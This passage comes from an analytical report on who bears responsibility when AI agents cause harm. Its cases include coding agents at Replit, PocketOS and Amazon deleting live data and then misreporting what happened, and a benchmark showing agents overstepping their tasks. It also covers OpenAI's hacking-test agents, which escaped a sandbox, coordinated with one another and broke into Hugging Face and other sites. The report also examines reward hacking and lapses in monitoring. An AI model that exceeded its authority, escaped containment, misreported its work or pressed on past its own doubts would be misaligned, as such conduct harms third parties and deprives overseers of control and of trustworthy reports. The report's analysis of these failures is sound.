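The move away from approvals also helps to show whether AI effort can replace an attacker's own effort, which the study of GitHub programmers could not. If each target requires half an hour of a person's attention, an attacker can handle at most 80 in a 40-hour week, however much computing they buy. In the website campaign, human labour no longer limited the number of break-ins, because an attempt cost about $4 and took almost no attention. Another $5,000 would have paid for roughly 1,200 more attempts and, at the same success rate, 100 more break-ins.

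The attacker's skill may still limit profit. Somebody has to sell the stolen data, negotiate a ransom or move the money, and the amateur failed at this stage. But the company has to investigate and repair a break-in whether or not the attacker profits.

### What the developer adds once it expects misuse

An attacker who leaves most of the work to an AI tool is as much to blame as one who does it all himself, just as a man who pays someone to burn down a warehouse is as guilty as if he had lit the match. The developer can also be at fault if it failed to take reasonable care.

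That depends partly on what the developer knew. By August 2025 Anthropic had published cases of criminals misusing Claude, and in November it predicted that attacks like the espionage campaign would become more effective. In September 2026 it wrote that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Anthropic usually can't know whether a particular new customer is a criminal, but it now has reason to expect that some are. The same applies to any competitor that reads these reports.

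Anthropic says it releases such models anyway because the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. This is a fair argument for giving defenders access, but it doesn't settle how carefully a company should monitor other users or how quickly it should step in. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests as they arrive on its most capable models, and that it sends people doing riskier security work through a verification programme. Such checks also hinder honest security testers, who do much of the same work as attackers. Fagerland found apparently legitimate tests on open Cairn panels too.

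The case against a developer is strongest when the attack would not have happened without its tool. A state espionage group would probably have spied on somebody without Claude, though more slowly and on fewer targets. The amateur might not have managed an attack at all. If a cheap and effective safeguard would have stopped him, a developer that left it out contributed much more to his victims' losses than it would have to those of the spies' victims. But this argument needs evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the attack, because a determined attacker may switch to another model.

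Account records can also point to the wrong person. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his activity appeared to be theirs. Colin Parsons, a startup founder, was charged $449 for AI services that hackers had used in his name. It is sensible to ask the account holder about an attack first, but the account holder is sometimes another victim.

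Control was even more divided in the website campaign. If Fagerland is right about the software, Anthropic made the harness, DeepSeek made the model, and Cairn's author published the program that coordinated the agents. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude would not have examined requests that went to a DeepSeek model. The company running that model was better placed to notice one customer attacking more than a thousand shops, unless the attacker ran it privately. Cairn's author wrote that the program was not designed for hacking and that harmful use of it was "not my intention". That is a good answer to an accusation of malice, but it leaves open whether the author could do anything to make the misuse harder now that it is public.

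## Faulty code and deleted data in ordinary use

Most people who use AI coding tools mean no harm, but the tools sometimes destroy their data or leave security holes in their software. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an app over 12 days and posting about the experiment as he went. Replit also hosted the app and its database.

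Lemkin declared a code freeze, which bars changes to the live system, but according to Fortune the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation, had panicked when some queries came back empty, and had broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent also rated the disaster 95 out of 100.

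The agent also wrongly wrote that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so Lemkin could not roll it back. Lemkin later announced in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Masad wrote that the company had heard "the 'code freeze' pain", which suggests that the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and that nothing in the product enforced it.

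The Stack thought the fuss was excessive and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. Lemkin partly agreed, telling Fortune that next time he would challenge such a statement. But he believed it only after the data had gone, so his trust could have prolonged the harm but not caused it. The deletion was an unrequested action, since he had forbidden any change. Replit had supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, so it had few other companies to blame.

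### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. It had bought its agent and its hosting from different companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the host was Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened on Friday 24 April 2026:

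1. The agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It needed permission to do so, and found an access token (a long password for software) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. The agent sent Railway a single command. Railway's interface deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups went too.

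The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane published his account that day, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered it within 30 minutes of learning of the deletion (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane got in touch, so this doesn't contradict Crane's complaint about a lost Saturday.

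Railway gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The company had restored everything from disaster backups it keeps at another site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Leib also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the story includes no reply from either.

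### Why a confession proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and the reply made his story famous.

A language model generates its answers from the text it is given. When the agent wrote its apology, that text included the rules, the command, the news that the data had gone and a question from an unhappy user. Another model that had no part in the deletion could probably have written much the same apology from the same transcript. The agent had no log of its reasons to consult, apart from any reasoning it had written down at the time. In a FreeBSD forum thread that borrowed Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It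 Confessed in Writing*, one programmer wrote, "you might as well say 'my tarot deck confessed to me'". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, which makes an apology likely whether or not it is accurate.

Parts of an agent's confession can still be true. Command records can confirm that an agent deleted something without first looking up what it was, but not that it "guessed" or, in the case of Replit's agent, "panicked". Replit's agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which is hard to reconcile with a 12-day experiment, and it was wrong about the rollback.

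In its confession, Crane's agent quoted a rule against destructive *git* commands that the user hasn't requested. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent had not used it to delete the volume. The agent extended the rule to cover a database, perhaps sensibly, but a reader who skips the wording will think the agent had been explicitly told not to delete storage. Futurism was right to warn that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

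Better evidence would be the commands, the agent's instructions, and anything the model wrote before it acted. An investigator could also repeat the task many times in a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. For example, if the agent stopped deleting volumes once the test login worked, that would be stronger evidence of the cause than any apology. One commenter in the FreeBSD thread suggested a similar test, with fake data as bait.

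Agents also report successes that haven't happened, and those reports can be more harmful than a bad explanation because people act on them. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. One of them, Natalie, emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice. The reset wiped Ash's email setup, and Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall it by hand. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

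Natalie had approved the reset, but she didn't own the email setup, and Chris hadn't agreed to lose it. Other agents in the study turned brief requests into background processes with no end point, then reported that they had finished. The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it can't show how often such things happen. Some agents kept to their limits under pressure. One refused to alter stored emails directly, even after a researcher pointed out that it technically could.

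### "You deleted it" and "the product ignored its instructions"

Each of the four companies involved at PocketOS could have prevented the deletion or made it less harmful.

| Party | What it contributed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user and operator) | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup of its own | Kept live credentials off the machine, and stored a recent copy with another company |
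| Cursor (agent product) | Its harness sent the command | Held back any command that deletes storage until a person approved it |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Its model produced the command | Trained and tested the model to stop and ask when it lacks access |
| Railway (infrastructure provider) | Deleted the volume at once | Delayed every deletion, made the token's powers obvious, and told Crane sooner that other backups existed |

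"You deleted it" is accurate about PocketOS's account, since the command carried the company's own token and Railway's interface handled it like any other valid request. PocketOS was also careless about backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a company whose customers can't work without its data should probably have a second copy less than three months old.

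But Crane didn't know that the token could delete anything, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had. Abdelwahab largely concedes the point, saying that the process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to choose and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, while Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds. But those kinds mostly limit where a token works, and Crane needed to limit what it could do. A token for managing the live site's web addresses, even if confined to the live environment, might still have been able to delete the live database.

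The second charge, that the product ignored its instructions, is weaker than Crane suggests. The rule about git didn't literally apply, and a rule never to guess is too vague to rule out any particular command. Crane also doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. The case against Cursor would be very strong if it ignored that setting. If he had turned the setting off to save time, he gave up the most obvious chance to stop the deletion.

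Still, a coding agent shouldn't need to be told not to take destructive actions outside its task. Crane had asked for work in the test environment, which didn't include taking a token from an unrelated file or deleting storage. The stronger complaint is that the model did something nobody had authorised and the harness didn't stop it. Cursor is harder to defend because, as Crane points out, its documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems.

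Railway could have taken the easiest precaution. It had already built the 48-hour delay for its website, and it extended the delay to the older interface within four days of the deletion. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements were in development before the deletion, which is further evidence that the delay was easy to add. The delay protects every customer, and it works equally well against an employee's mistaken command. By the Hand formula, that makes Railway's omission look worse than PocketOS's failure to guess what its token could do, whatever liability the companies' terms of service allow them to disclaim. If the disaster copies had not existed, PocketOS would bear the most responsibility, because only it knew how much its customers depended on the data.

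Other users have blamed themselves. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on his new laptop made the automation misidentify which system was real. It erased the live site and years of course data, which he recovered with help from Amazon's cloud division. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). This case is much closer to careless use than PocketOS's, because the error began with his own laptop setup, whereas PocketOS's agent went beyond its task to find a token.

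### What Amazon means by "user error"

Amazon builds the agent Kiro, runs it on its own cloud and gives it to its engineers. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that some of them had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", PC Gamer reports.

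Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI, because somebody had given a role too much access. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or if a person had done the work by hand. It denied that a second outage had happened. It also began requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

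Both explanations can be true. The extra access made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why that access was used to delete a working environment. An engineer with the same permissions might well have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment, the part of the newspaper's story that concerns AI. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation about permissions. Whether the user or the tool was at fault makes little difference to customers, because the "user" was Amazon's own employee.

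A similar dispute followed in March, after four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one feature of the incidents, and new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" as one of the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

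Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems should not have let one mistake spread so far. That description is odd, since the outage began with an AI tool's bad advice, though the wiki might also have misled an engineer who read it directly. The engineer could have checked the advice, somebody could have updated the wiki, and Amazon could have limited the damage from a single change.

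Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wanted more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. Treadwell did write that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site, according to documents that Roytburg describes. Amazon has publicly played down AI's part in the outages, but the internal note suggests that at least some managers suspected a pattern.

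### How often agents do more than anyone asked

Spectacular failures get the most publicity, so public stories are a poor guide to ordinary work. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents more systematically, building about 7,400 small tasks, mostly from 115 real software projects. They checked what each agent had changed as well as whether it had finished the task. The three types of task were writing a missing piece of code, deleting or moving files, and running or testing existing code.

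Each attempt gets eleven pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent deleted a file nobody had asked it to delete, created extra files, or changed the computer's setup unnecessarily. One of the eleven is whether it failed at the task. Do and colleagues tested three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so the rates probably don't describe the best agents of late 2026.

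In the study, agents deleted files without being asked in up to 24% of file-management attempts, and changed the computer's setup unnecessarily in up to 53% of attempts to run or test code. The study's most alarming number, 98.5%, concerns which files an agent read, not damage. In that share of attempts to run or test code, one agent either didn't read all the files it should have or read files it didn't need.

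When Claude Code had to run or test code, it failed at only 0.5% of the tasks, but it created files nobody had requested in 79% of attempts and changed the setup unnecessarily in 28%. A score based only on finished work would have made it look almost perfect. Most of the extra files were probably harmless test scripts. A human programmer might have left a few too, but the study has no human baseline.

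The design of the harness can also affect how often the same model makes mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands changed the setup unnecessarily in 53% of attempts to run or test code, while smolagents did so in 11%. They failed a similar share of the tasks, so the difference isn't just that one agent gave up sooner.

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the overstepping, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first added written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before acting. Next they tried five narrower tools, one of which can change only a single function in a file. Their final system, CODE-KIT, uses another model to pick only the rules and tools that suit each task. The table shows the average across all eleven checks and how often agents deleted files without being asked.

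| Safeguard | smolagents, average | smolagents, deletions | OpenHands, average | OpenHands, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 3.3% | 18.2% | 7.0% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Narrower tools | 10.5% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 4.4% |

Written rules barely changed the averages, and smolagents made more unrequested deletions with the rules than without them. Narrower tools helped somewhat, but smolagents failed at many more tasks when it had all five. CODE-KIT cut the averages by 52% and 32%, but reduced deletions by only about a quarter in smolagents and just over a third in OpenHands. Much of the overall improvement came from agents reading the right files and leaving existing code alone.

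CODE-KIT doesn't enforce restrictions either. In OpenHands, agents still had the ordinary file editor and command line, and sometimes used them to get around the narrower tools. Do and colleagues conclude that the harness has to enforce permissions across every tool. Crane had reached much the same view from painful experience, writing that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Operators who rely on written instructions to protect a live database are therefore taking a risk that is now well documented, as are companies that sell such instructions as a guardrail.

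Some of these numbers depend on another model's judgement. That model agreed with human graders more than 90% of the time on the files an agent had read and on changes to the setup, but only 72% of the time on whether the agent had done what it was told. The deletion figures are more reliable because a program compared the files before and after each attempt.

### Flaws in code that people accept

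People notice a deleted database immediately, but faulty code can seem fine for months. Suppose an agent writes a page where dental patients view their appointments. The page checks that a patient has logged in, but not that the appointment belongs to that patient, so any logged-in patient can read another patient's records by changing a number in the web address. The programmer tests the page with one patient's account, sees the right appointment and publishes it. The agent has stayed within its authority and followed its instructions, but it has written faulty code, and the programmer has accepted it.

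David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about a real case in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. He said a quick reviewer might have approved the code, which would then have taken down the live database.

People also write a lot of insecure code, and Nolan reports two comparisons that bear on whether AI makes such flaws more common. CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests from open projects in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds, not only security flaws, in AI-written code as in human-written code. Apiiro found that programmers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who did not. Both companies have an interest in the result, since CodeRabbit sells code review and Apiiro sells security software.

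The two numbers are closer than they look if Apiiro's counts all the issues that a person introduces. People who use AI also write more code, about 8.4 times as many lines with interactive agents by Demirer and colleagues' figures. If the output of Apiiro's programmers rose by the same factor, ten times as many issues would mean only about 1.2 times as many per line. Their output may well have risen by less, in which case the code itself was worse. The headline figure can't show whether AI code is more dangerous or there is just more of it unless we also know how much they wrote.

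For the people affected, the total number of issues matters more than the number per pull request. If programmers submitted 65% more pull requests, as in the same study, and each contained 1.7 times as many issues, reviewers would face about 2.8 times as many issues. This is an upper estimate for a programmer who uses AI only some of the time, because it assumes that AI wrote all the code in the larger set and none in the smaller. How many of those issues reach customers depends on how well people can still check the work.

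Nolan reports that METR, which is not in the code-checking business, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test. This finding concerns code quality in general, not security. All three findings predate the models of late 2026, which may write safer code.

The amplification view fits faulty code better than it fits the deletion at PocketOS, because a programmer chose to publish the appointments page and could have tested it with a second patient's account. But many programmers use the same few models. If one of those models regularly writes code that doesn't check whose records it is showing, the same flaw will appear in thousands of unrelated programs, and the model's developer is best placed to fix it.

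## Harm that nobody asked for: the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Four companies were involved in the deletion at PocketOS, and each could point to something another had done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test that Hugging Face had no part in. OpenAI had far fewer others to blame because it was the developer, operator and user at once. It had trained the models, built the test environment, chosen the tasks and started the agents.

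### What OpenAI asked for

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent attacks a practice program through a particular security flaw and retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and put them in sandboxes, virtual computers with no direct access to the internet.

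OpenAI had asked for an attack, but only on a program inside the sandbox. On 8 July, the controls meant to keep the agents inside it failed. The agents reached the internet, exchanged messages and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure, obtained passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

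The intrusion was reward hacking on a large scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out without solving the task. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test's scoring program also checks how an agent got its flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

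IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents opened only five customer datasets. All five seemed to be related to ExploitGym or a similar test. No customers lost their bookings, as PocketOS's did, but Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find out what had happened. The agents had also used strangers' accounts on four other services.

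### Who noticed, and when

Most of this timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchange messages with others and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test need not stop |
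| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI investigated, fixed the problems it had found and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
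| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were behind the intrusion |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and outside investigators published theirs |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company took a week to learn what its agents had done.

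On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had not identified the model behind the autonomous system of agents responsible for the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the signs in May and June, which it made public in August.

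The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. That doesn't match the August report, in which OpenAI's own alert came first and OpenAI then approached Hugging Face. But the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, and OpenAI made the connection only when the two companies found they were dealing with the same stolen passwords.

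### What people chose and what nobody chose

People at OpenAI made several decisions that contributed to the intrusion:

- *Safeguards.* They turned off the filters that normally stop OpenAI's models from helping with hacking, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do.
- *Persistence.* They had trained the research model that led the intrusion to keep working for a long time and to collaborate with other agents. They also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can.
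- *Unsolved tasks.* None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but the agents received them anyway.
- *Monitoring.* OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it monitored most of its internal coding agents this way. It didn't do so in these tests.
- *Warnings.* Staff had seen agents misbehave in late May and again in June. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the agents' messages to each other or understand what they meant, and the tests resumed.

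There were good reasons for some of these decisions. Testing with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the model. But turning them off left the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else, which was a reason to watch it more closely.

A test needs some unsolved tasks to detect further progress, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI gave the agents little reason to stop trying. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken.

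Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do any of the following:

- leave the sandbox
- exchange messages with agents working on other tasks
- break into Hugging Face or use strangers' accounts
- carry on when their own written reasoning raised doubts.

In one case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

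The intrusion was clearly an unrequested action. It was also careless use if reasonable care by OpenAI would have prevented it, which is disputed.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

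They also found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, but most continued. The instructions had told them to use only the intended flaw, so a vague request can't explain the intrusion. These instructions didn't stop agents that were able to break them, just as coding agents ignored written rules in Do and colleagues' experiments.

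The investigators, who took no payment, had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could study, in practice about a week in July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues write that the model made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

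The limits on the review's scope matter most for deciding who is responsible. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it had handled the earlier warnings, or whether the intrusion belonged to a wider pattern. Fortune (2026) notes that the review also excluded a separate break-in by the agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did, while evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and decided comes mostly from the company itself. California complains that OpenAI has given the state's investigators little beyond public material.

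### "No human directed" and "entirely foreseeable"

OpenAI says the intrusion is evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California says it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

Harm can be foreseeable even if nobody directed it. A farmer who leaves a gate open can foresee that his cattle may end up on the road, even if he can't know which car they will hit. Nobody could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July, but California's argument requires only that OpenAI could have foreseen the general danger that agents in a hacking test might get out and misuse other people's systems. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that in hindsight some early signs should have led it to respond sooner.

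The two sides do disagree about how surprising the intrusion was. OpenAI's technical report describes it as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But somebody at OpenAI already knew about each of these, since the company had trained the model to be persistent, its own results showed which tasks no model had solved, and its staff had seen the messages. The combination wasn't entirely new either. In late June, agents working on the same test had used the same kind of message board while breaking into an internal service. The July intrusion differed in that the agents reached another company's live systems.

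OpenAI has some good answers. After it closed the escape route it knew about, the agents got out by finding software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI also believes this was the first time a group of agents had carried out such an attack without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier case to learn from. Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. An on-call engineer who sees an agent behave strangely during a hacking test may reasonably think that the test is meant to produce such behaviour.

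Still, OpenAI could have used better monitoring as a precaution. It estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring available in July might have done worse, since OpenAI had studied the intrusion by August. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one and let the test continue. But OpenAI already used such monitoring elsewhere, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Under the Hand formula, the failure to monitor these tests this way is hard to defend unless doing so would have been very expensive, and OpenAI has not said that it would.

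OpenAI's own practice had also set a standard of reasonable care before the harm, as the amplification view requires, and the tests fell short of it. Someone who traces harm to people can therefore fairly trace much of this harm to people at OpenAI. But their lapses don't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had mentioned to them. The capability view explains this better, especially since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the longer it let them reason.

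Some of the accusations go further than the evidence. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI, on behalf of 15 states, of a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI had a sandbox and monitoring that raised alerts, so it would be fairer to call its oversight inadequate. California also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That may be right, but careful organisations miss warnings too, and the timeline alone can't show why OpenAI missed these. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but a company can be careless without intending harm.

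### More than 80 losses of control

The intrusion may not have been an outlier. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when California sued, at most about a third of California's figure.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents to the state, and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The figure doesn't show how often agents lose control, because it doesn't account for the enormous number that OpenAI runs, including tens of thousands in the July tests alone. The total also depends on what counts as losing control, and a lower threshold could presumably turn 80 incidents into thousands. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining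 tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Most details of the individual cases in this table come from two articles in The Indian Express, *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* and *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026).

| Whose site or data | What OpenAI's agents did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
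| DseWiki, a German wiki | Used it as a message board, with over 18,000 posts | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Tried other routes after the site refused access, and got in | Australian officials, 23 September |
| US Census Bureau, Securities and Exchange Commission and others | Tried to get around security measures to obtain public information, and republished some of it | OpenAI, 25 September |
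| ChatGPT users who had let OpenAI train on their data | Put 53 of their images on outside websites | OpenAI, 25 September |

Australian officials said there was no evidence that the agents had seen anyone's personal Medicare information. None of these cases was nearly as severe as the Hugging Face case, and in July OpenAI said it had found no others of comparable severity. In October, however, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

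The German case could also strengthen California's argument about foresight. DseWiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who uncovered the case took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion that its agents were misusing somebody else's website. The evidence is indirect, because it depends on who visited the wiki and when.

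OpenAI acknowledged the episode only after Reuters had reported it, although its officials had known for weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and communicated it in research publications. That approach is reasonable when a model cheats inside a test, but it makes less sense when agents use other people's websites, because the owners need to know whom to ask to stop them. DseWiki's moderators had to delete pages without that information. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents and published six reports under it in September.

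OpenAI's response to alerts has improved less clearly. On 20 September, an agent in a restricted environment contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. California alleges that the run continued for another two hours. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was one of those, staff should have stopped the run after about 45 minutes.

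### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. KPBS confirms that Anthropic and Meta have said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The Indian Express also lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies whose agents have been involved in breaches since May 2026.

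Outside testers have found the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Models tried to compromise outside systems during security tests in July, and sometimes succeeded. The people who set up the tests may be partly to blame. OpenAI writes that a misconfigured testing environment gave models access to the internet, so they didn't need to escape. But internet access did not give the models permission to attack outside systems.

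These cases show that the behaviour isn't peculiar to OpenAI's training methods, but they do little to help OpenAI's defence. If every major lab knows that its agents sometimes attack systems outside a test, each can foresee that this may happen in its next test. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being the only one in court, but that is a separate question from whether it took enough care.

### How far the tests bear on customers' tools

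A company that uses a coding agent could reasonably think that these intrusions don't concern it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and has since restricted access to. They worked without the usual filters on a test that asked for hacking, and some reasoned for far longer than a customer could pay for.

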